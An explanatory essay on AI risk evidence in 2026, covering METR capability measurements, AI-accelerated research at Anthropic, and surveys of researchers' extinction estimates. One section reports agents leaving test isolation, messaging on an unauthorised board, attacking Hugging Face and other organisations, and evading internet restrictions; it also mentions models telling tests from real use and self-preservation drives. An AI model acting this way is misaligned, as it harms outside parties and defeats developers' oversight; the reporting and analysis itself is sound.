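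How much a warning should change your mind depends on how much more likely the person is to give it if it is true than if it is false. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance your water is contaminated. A salesman would warn you 90% of the time if it were and 80% of the time if it weren't, so his warning should raise your estimate only to about 11%. A neighbour with nothing to sell would warn you 60% of the time if it were and 10% of the time if it weren't, so her warning should raise your estimate to 40%.

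If you put the risk at 10% and then hear a warning from a salesman who would give it whatever the facts, you have no reason to change your estimate. Even if AI companies' warnings are worthless as evidence because the companies profit from them, that doesn't show that AI is safe.

Coxon's decision to give up his shares makes him more like the neighbour, but it shows only that he believes what he says. Forlini complains that Coxon named no dangerous project and produced no documents, and Ball complains that nobody asked how Hubinger had arrived at his number. Insiders may know something the public doesn't. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that the companies work with new models weeks before their release and see early data on later ones. But unless insiders share what they have seen, outsiders can only decide how far to trust them.

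Judging an argument does not require that kind of trust. Bengio's motives do not affect whether an AI with a task to finish would have a reason to avoid being switched off, and researchers can test whether existing systems act to avoid it.

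## What AI's record shows about capability and control

People who fear an AI takeover and people who expect AI to stay controllable disagree partly about facts. Researchers can now measure how fast AI systems are becoming more capable and, to some extent, how much those systems speed up AI research. They can also study cases in which AI agents exceeded the limits people had set. This evidence grew a great deal in 2026, but AI companies still keep much of the best of it private.

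### How long a task AI can complete

The most widely quoted measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and averages their successful times to get each task's length. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers fit a logistic curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

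*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that probability is one half. If *b* is 1, the probability for a task a quarter as long as *h* is 1/1.25, or 80%. A model with a four-hour horizon at 50% reliability would then have a one-hour horizon at 80%.

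Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a short series from METR's chart.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In March, it corrected an error that had affected its measurements, and more recent estimates are closer to four months.

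The last figure in the table is very uncertain, since METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, but the long-term trend is fast anywhere in that range. Going from GPT-4's four minutes to 12 hours takes seven and a half doublings, or one every 4.7 months. The doubling time would be 5.6 months if the true figure for Opus 4.6 were 5 hours, and 3.5 months if it were 66 hours. However, the uncertainty makes it hard to tell whether progress sped up in early 2026.

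METR can measure a model accurately only if its tasks include many that the model fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

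### What the scores leave out

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can usually check the answers, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do whatever a professional does in 12 hours. The people METR times are also new to each task, like a contractor on the first day. Someone who already knew the project might finish far sooner.

A 50% horizon describes an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who didn't know which tasks it could do reliably would have to check all the work.

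Equal multiples on METR's chart also differ in how hard they are to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. He found that tasks became only slightly harder for AI as their length rose from 2 to 30 minutes. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 fell within the 2-to-30-minute range, whereas the later rise to 12 hours did not, so the recent progress is more impressive.

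Broader measures also show rapid improvement. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale called the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Epoch gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8, GPT-5 a score of 150 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, a score of 167. A point on this scale has no obvious everyday meaning, but Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five points have corresponded to a doubling of METR's 80% time horizon.

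Epoch's FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, went from almost unsolved to almost fully solved in little more than a year. The best AI scored about 5% on its hardest tier when Epoch launched that tier in July 2025. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch had corrected the test in between, after finding errors in 42% of its problems, so the two scores are not from exactly the same set, but the corrections alone could hardly explain such a large rise.

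Ordinary office work has proved harder. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index.

Naam thinks the best-known charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice. Using internal data that Google and OpenAI published, he estimates that Google's AI completes tasks of about 9 minutes with 80% reliability, and OpenAI's completes tasks of about 16 minutes. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates were still 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

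The OpenAI data look better when less reliability is required. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that from March to October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Agents working alone succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

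Better agents may not explain the whole rise, because researchers may also have learned over those months which jobs to give them. Still, the workplace data and the benchmarks both show fast improvement. They differ on how much AI can already do without help, and the workplace data are more relevant to that question.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Recursive self-improvement requires AI to do AI research, and AI companies say it already does a good deal of it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude wrote much of it, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. In September, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research work, up from under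 1% in February, but the ratings came from its own models.

METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that scores on the company's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had become roughly twice as fast, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

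METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but stressed that this number was very uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic staff had said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave those answers very little weight, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

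Anthropic had been more cautious in public. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

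Anthropic would reach a threshold in its safety policy if progress were twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI were plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed an early warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low. In November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the policy's threshold. METR's margin of error is too wide to show whether the speed-up is slightly above or below two.

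Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) also argues that doubling overall progress implies a much larger boost to researchers, because progress comes from both more training compute and better methods. If each normally supplies half of progress and compute keeps growing at its usual rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double, because ½ + 3 × ½ = 2. If methods normally supply two-thirds, they need to improve 2.5 times as fast.

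Finding better methods takes researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the work:

pace of discovery ∝ √(work × experiment compute)

Discovering methods two to three times as fast with the same experiment compute therefore takes four to nine times as much work. Cotra raises this to about ten times because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. She writes that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if better AI keeps adding to researchers' output in this way.

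The forecast depends on the assumption that the pace of progress rises with the square root of the work. If experiments were a tighter constraint and the pace rose only with the fourth root, each doubling of the pace would take 16 times as much work. AI could then greatly increase researchers' output and still produce only a modest further acceleration. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

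The acceleration so far has other possible explanations. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's apparent speed-up in public data came from catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. Their finding is partly compatible with METR's, because a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without its training compute growing any faster. METR notes that its starting period may have been unusually slow, and that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate the improvement.

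Two smaller METR studies had mixed results. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 to make a training program run faster. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6. That is a 1.8-fold gain between model generations, but on a single task with an easily measured result.

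The other study tested whether AI could improve a program that volunteers had worked on for nearly two years. They had cut the time needed to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run trying to cut it further. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made gains of about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that people spent about $2,500 for each 1%, so human labour was better value at that budget. Newer models might do better, but the result shows how much harder improvements are to find once people have found the obvious ones.

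Outsiders cannot properly check METR's main finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying that details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

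KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR takes no payment for this work, but that AI companies give it access and let it use their models for free. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes critics who question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. This is a fair concern, although METR did publish a finding that Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration.

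Reasonably good evidence supports a roughly twofold speed-up. The claim that this speed-up will keep reinforcing itself until AI far surpasses people has much weaker support, because it relies on extending a one-year trend with a model whose main assumptions nobody has tested at that scale.

### Agents that reached outside systems

Capability would be less worrying if AI systems reliably stayed within the limits people set. In several incidents in 2026, they did not.

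OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which METR published in August, found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

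This is the best-documented of the incidents, with METR and the safety research group Redwood Research each publishing a report alongside OpenAI's. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack on 16 July, and only after that, on 20 July, did OpenAI conclude that its own agents were probably responsible.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April, the Anadolu Agency reported. One of the models released harmful code that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September. Public accounts of these cases rely mainly on the company's statements, so the cases are less well verified than the attack on Hugging Face.

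The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

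### Poor test security or a growing control problem

Many of these failures began with ordinary human mistakes. Anthropic had misconfigured its tests, and Melanie Mitchell blames the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's engineers, who left a route to the internet open. The companies had also asked the agents in the cybersecurity tests to find ways into computer systems, so an agent could break into the wrong computer without having any goal of its own. On this reading, the remedy is better isolation and closer monitoring, much as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

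Paul Christiano and others see a growing control problem because of what the agents did once the barriers failed. Nobody had told OpenAI's agents to set up a shared message board or to investigate how their test was scored. The failures also continued after OpenAI knew about the danger. The company paused some training for two weeks in August and strengthened its controls, but the agent that consulted an outside chatbot got past them in September.

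These readings are compatible. An open route to the internet explains how the agents reached Hugging Face, but not why hundreds of them used it to attack another company. Well-aligned agents would have stayed within the test even with the route open. So the agents' behaviour was at fault, and poor security let it harm outsiders. If developers fix only the security, they will depend on every barrier holding against systems that are getting better at finding gaps.

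It is harder to show that the problem is growing. The companies have not said how many test runs passed without incident, so there is no rate to compare from month to month. They probably looked harder for failures after July, which would have increased the number they found. Anthropic's earliest known breach dates from April but became public only at the end of July, so others may have gone unnoticed before then.

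The companies have responded, as people who trust ordinary engineering would expect. OpenAI's documented working time on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September, and grew faster after the Hugging Face attack. But hours worked don't show whether the next model will be easier to control.

In February, before these incidents, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al.) concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed to cause a loss of control. It also found that systems were improving at relevant skills, such as working autonomously, and that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Developers could therefore miss a dangerous ability before release.

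The incidents do not contradict the first of those conclusions. OpenAI contained its agents once it had traced the attack to them. It noticed too late in July, which was a serious failure, but a different one from being unable to stop a system it was trying to stop.

### How far this is from extinction

AI's rapid progress supports the first premise of Joseph Carlsmith's argument, that people will be able to build systems capable of taking power. The incidents support part of a later premise, because agents sought access that nobody had meant them to have. But the Hugging Face attack caused far less than the trillion dollars of damage in that premise, and nothing close to the permanent loss of human power in the next. For such an attack to lead to extinction, the agents would have to keep their access while people tried to remove it, then gain enough power to defeat everyone who opposed them.

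The failures are still evidence about the danger, because a developer that cannot keep today's agents inside a test has given people little reason to trust it with much more capable ones. They are weak evidence about how probable extinction is, since both sides can explain them. A trend in how often such failures happen as models improve would be stronger evidence, but measuring it would require companies to publish how often their agents exceed their limits, including in runs where no outsider noticed.

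## What AI researchers believe, and why they disagree

In September 2016, Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that the experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He had emailed 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who are senior researchers, and asked when they expected superintelligence as Nick Bostrom defines it. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni combined the last two groups and concluded that 92.5% thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

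Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that November. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell, one of the fellows, had himself answered "more than 25 years", although he was among the best-known people warning about the risk. By the same figures, three-quarters of the fellows expected superintelligence eventually.

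Etzioni had good evidence that few senior researchers expected superintelligence soon, but none about how dangerous they thought it would be. Later surveys asked about extinction directly, but the answers depend heavily on the question.

### Four questions about extinction

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, from October 2023, which 2,778 people answered. All had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Respondents were told to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist one day. They then gave probabilities, adding up to 100%, for its possible long-run effects on humanity, from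 extremely good to extremely bad.

Each respondent also got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that high-level machine intelligence has an extremely bad effect, such as human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
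| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. Answers from the same 1,321 people can therefore be reported as "the average researcher says 16%" or "the typical researcher says 5%."

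The last row is odd because people who read the narrower question, about loss of control, gave higher estimates. Loss of control is only one way AI could end or disempower humanity, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and the 3.2-point gap between the means is more than twice what chance alone would usually produce. A similar gap appeared in 2022. Perhaps naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine, so it seems more likely.

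The first row is also puzzling. Its mean was 9%, far below the others, even though respondents were asked to suppose that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which should raise the estimate. Dividing 100% among several outcomes forces people to consider the good ones too, and any probability they give to those leaves less for the worst. Some respondents may also have had different outcomes in mind, since the first question is only about an "extremely bad" outcome, with extinction as an example.

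Predictions about dates vary even more. Grace and colleagues found that researchers gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2047, but gave machines able to do every occupation an even chance only by 2116. High-level machine intelligence is defined by tasks, and an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Researchers asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded them of difficulties, but nobody knows why the gap is so large.

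These inconsistencies make it unwise to rely on any exact figure, but the answers still have some value. All four questions produced a median of at least 5%. If most researchers thought extinction was impossible, at least one wording should have produced a median close to zero.

Many optimists were also worried. Although 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. These views are compatible, just as a surgeon can expect an operation to succeed and still warn the patient that it might be fatal.

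### The survey published in September 2026

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's Hungarian report on the results, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the general question about extinction or disempowerment. The median in 2023 was 5%.

The median researcher's estimate doubled, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when only a few people change their minds. When AI Impacts combined the three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%. If a few more had answered 5%, the combined median would have stayed below 10%.

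The spread of estimates is more informative than the median. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers put the probability of the end of human control at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. His conclusion that the field can't agree on anything is too strong, because even a sceptic who says 1% is giving a probability that no engineer would accept for a bridge collapse. But the range does rule out the claims that AI researchers as a group regard catastrophe as likely or as absurd.

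Respondents now put even odds on high-level machine intelligence by 2042, five years earlier than in the previous survey. In 2016, Etzioni's fellows chose "more than 25 years" for superintelligence, which meant after 2041. Etzioni took that answer to mean "beyond the foreseeable horizon", but 2041 is now close to the middle of researchers' range for high-level machine intelligence, which is a lower bar than superintelligence.

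Researchers also gave these answers before the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026, and before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A newer survey suggests that support for slowing AI may have grown since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, when AI Impacts asked researchers what speed of progress would make them most optimistic, 35% chose slower, 38% faster and 27% the current speed. Slowing the most advanced AI is a narrower proposal than slowing all AI, so comparing the two results may exaggerate the change.

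### Why so few name extinction as their main worry

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes reading and sorting the answers by hand. Of 3,718 answers, 10.6% mentioned malicious use, 9.9% other misuse, 8.8% misinformation, 7.1% jobs and only 3.4% existential risk. According to the article's subtitle, the survey suggests that researchers are not concerned about existential risk.

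This result and AI Impacts' median of 5% can both be correct. Suppose 100 researchers each see a 5% chance that AI will someday cause extinction, and a nearly 100% chance that it is already spreading falsehoods. Their median estimate for extinction is 5%, but 97 of them might name something else as their biggest worry.

In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and 86% said false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The respondents' median estimate of the probability of extinction-level outcomes was 5%.

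The 3.4% also depends on how Karanam sorted the answers. She put worries about keeping AI aligned and under control in a separate category, which accounted for 4.0%. The percentages in her table add up to about 137%, so some answers must have gone into more than one category. Existential risk and control together covered between 4.0% and 7.4% of answers. That is still a small share, but control is the problem that Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano think could lead to catastrophe. Karanam herself writes that the 3% figure is incomplete.

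Karanam's result is better evidence of what researchers have on their minds than AI Impacts' data, which are more useful for learning what odds they give when asked. If a 5% chance of losing everything weighed on researchers as heavily as one would expect, more of them would presumably have named it. Many may think of the risk as distant, or may never have worked out what their own estimate implies. The Argument found something similar among American voters, most of whom did not name AI as a top issue even when they thought extinction likely.

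### Catastrophes that fall far short of extinction

A third group of experts gave figures that sound more alarming than AI Impacts' but refer to a much smaller disaster. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 people from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, then see everyone's ratings and reasons and may revise their own.

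For each of 24 risks, experts estimated the probability of five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Assuming governments and companies took no further precautions, the panel gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. "Dangerous capabilities", such as skill at deception or cyberattacks, had the highest chance at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. The panel thought practical, affordable precautions would cut the figure for dangerous capabilities to about 12% and the figure for misaligned AI from about 17% to 9%.

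In this study, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or very severe damage to something like democracy. Hurricane Katrina, for example, did more than $100 billion of damage. The panel's figures therefore can't be compared with a p(doom), and they don't measure how many experts expect extinction. Environmental harm and unemployment were among the five risks that stayed above 10% even with precautions, but few people would expect either to cause human extinction within five years.

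Saeri and colleagues also drew their panel from a different group, people who study or manage harm from AI, and let some of them nominate themselves. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so each figure comes from 34 to 163 people who had chosen to work on that danger. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may worry more than other experts.

Every participant also chose three top concerns. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth of the 24 risks for severity. So even within one panel, the risks people worried about most were not always those they expected to do the most damage, which is another reason not to infer a probability from a list of worries.

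### Who replies, and who pays

AI Impacts got replies from 15% of the people it contacted for its 2023 survey and from about 10% for the next one. If worried researchers reply more often than others, the results will exaggerate how worried researchers are.

It is possible to work out how large this bias would need to be. Suppose a share *s* of respondents gave at least 10%, and that people with such views were *k* times as likely to reply as everyone else. The true share among all the researchers invited is then

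(*s*/*k*) / (*s*/*k* + 1 − *s*).

In the latest survey, 51% of the researchers who replied were worried. If worried researchers were twice as likely as others to reply, the true share would be 34%. For the true share to be 10%, they would have to be about nine times as likely to reply.

A ninefold difference seems implausible, given how AI Impacts recruits respondents. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, not risk. AI Impacts also offered each person $50, which attracts people with no interest in the subject. About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few can have quit when they reached the questions about extinction.

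Grace also found a median of 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is strong evidence that committed worriers did not produce the result, but it also weakens the result as expert testimony. Some of these respondents chose an option whose example was "I can't remember thinking about this", so although they know how to train a neural network, their 5% may be little more than a first guess.

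Other biases could push the other way. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply, and those who did gave higher estimates of the risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. Researchers at the leading companies are probably also underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to. Nobody knows the net effect of these biases, but the UCL survey is no less vulnerable to them. Only 4% of the people UCL contacted replied, according to its rival AI Impacts.

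Selection can matter much more in interviews with volunteers. Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about AI, filmed current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and published the first 12 interviews in 2026. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss, while Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade found its speakers through its own contacts and says that they are not representative, so the interviews help explain why some insiders are afraid but can't be used to estimate how many are.

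Critics have also suggested that AI Impacts might shape its survey to please donors who worry about AI. Grace replies that this kind of work is easy to fund, and that much of the money she raises goes to respondents. She thinks it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce bias to thank the donor.

The first half of that reply is weak, since donors might fund the work readily because they like the results. Her team published the full questionnaire and registered its plans for the 2023 analysis in advance, which is more reassuring. A group with no such donors could put the same questions to the same researchers. A median near zero would support the suspicion somewhat.

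A more technical objection is that people who say "5%" might mean something far smaller. In one experiment, college graduates gave estimates almost a million times lower after seeing examples of very rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace answers that a researcher who believed the chance was one in a million and wanted to write a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Her answer is persuasive for the median estimate, but it doesn't show that anyone can tell a 5% risk of extinction from a 2% one.

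### AI as a tool or as an agent

Researchers disagree more about some parts of the case for worry than others. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 54% of respondents called the alignment problem very important or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. They were more doubtful that AI would seek power. Grace and colleagues asked them about 11 traits that some of the best AI systems might have in 2043, and the median answer was below an even chance only for "take actions to attain power". Joseph Carlsmith's argument depends on that trait, so a researcher can take alignment seriously and still reject his conclusion.

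In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field looked for the beliefs behind such differences. He emailed 1,090 people with graduate training, publications or jobs in AI, and 111 took part, two-thirds of them academics. Participants rated nine statements from strong disagreement to strong agreement and said how well they knew several technical terms.

Their answers tended to fall into two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They thought future AI would have no goals of its own, that people could always turn it off, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. They also wanted AGI sooner. People in the second saw AI as an agent that might escape control. They expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and wanted AI researchers to be concerned about catastrophe.

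The clusters are tendencies, and many people held beliefs from both. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% thought people generally overstated those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Someone who thinks the risk is 2% and hears colleagues say 50% could reasonably hold both views.

Field also found that many participants didn't know basic AI safety terms. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. The term refers to the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as the self-preservation that worries Yoshua Bengio. Researchers who didn't know the term could still have known the idea.

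Participants who knew the term were less likely to say that others overstated the risk. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but his data support this only slightly. The correlation was −0.23, so only about 5% of the variation in opinion (the correlation squared) was associated with knowing the term.

The groups he compared were also small. Only 15% of people familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) thought that we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the familiar group had at most 26 people, so 15% is about four people. The sample included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that paid for the study. They knew the terms and were by far the most worried, so they may account for much of the pattern.

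The correlation also can't show which came first. Reading about instrumental convergence might make people worry, or people who already worry might read about it. Field tested this in a small experiment, giving participants one of four short texts, including Russell's case for taking alignment seriously and an ordinary news article that didn't discuss extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance, and only 87 people got that far. The result counts against the idea that sceptics would change their minds if someone simply showed them the argument, but it doesn't refute Field's suggestion, because a few minutes' reading is a poor substitute for years of study.

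Field's participants also disagreed about whether existing methods could produce AGI. Safety researchers tended to think they could, while academics and industry researchers tended to doubt it. Someone who thinks today's methods will never lead to AGI can fully understand instrumental convergence and still see no reason to worry about it yet.

Researchers' views may also depend on where they work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive progress. Company researchers see their own systems doing more of the work each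 month, which is relevant evidence, but they also have a stronger motive to believe that their employer is close to a major breakthrough. The interviews can't show which of these explains the difference.

### What happened when the two sides talked

If people disagree because they haven't heard each other's arguments, a long and well-organised discussion should reduce the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make better predictions, tried such a discussion in the 2023 study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The institute paid the 11 concerned and 11 sceptical participants to read background material, debate and forecast, and each spent between 25 and 100 hours doing so. Rosenberg and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration, because opponents work together to find out what divides them.

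Before the discussion, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.1%. Afterwards, the medians had moved only to 20% and 0.12%.

Misunderstanding does not explain the result, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys. Both groups also put the chance at around 90% that, by 2100, AI would outperform people at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

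The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by about 2045, whereas the sceptics' median date was 2450. The sceptics also thought that AI was less likely to develop goals that led to extinction, that killing every human would remain hard even for a very advanced system, and that society would respond better to the danger. These differences help explain why the two groups gave such similar forecasts when the question covered a thousand years and included disasters short of extinction.

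These expectations came from different starting points. Sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived a great deal. Concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Both are real historical patterns, but we can't tell from history which one AI will follow. The concerned group was also more willing to trust an argument with many logical steps. The sceptics had seen too many such arguments fail, and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in actual systems.

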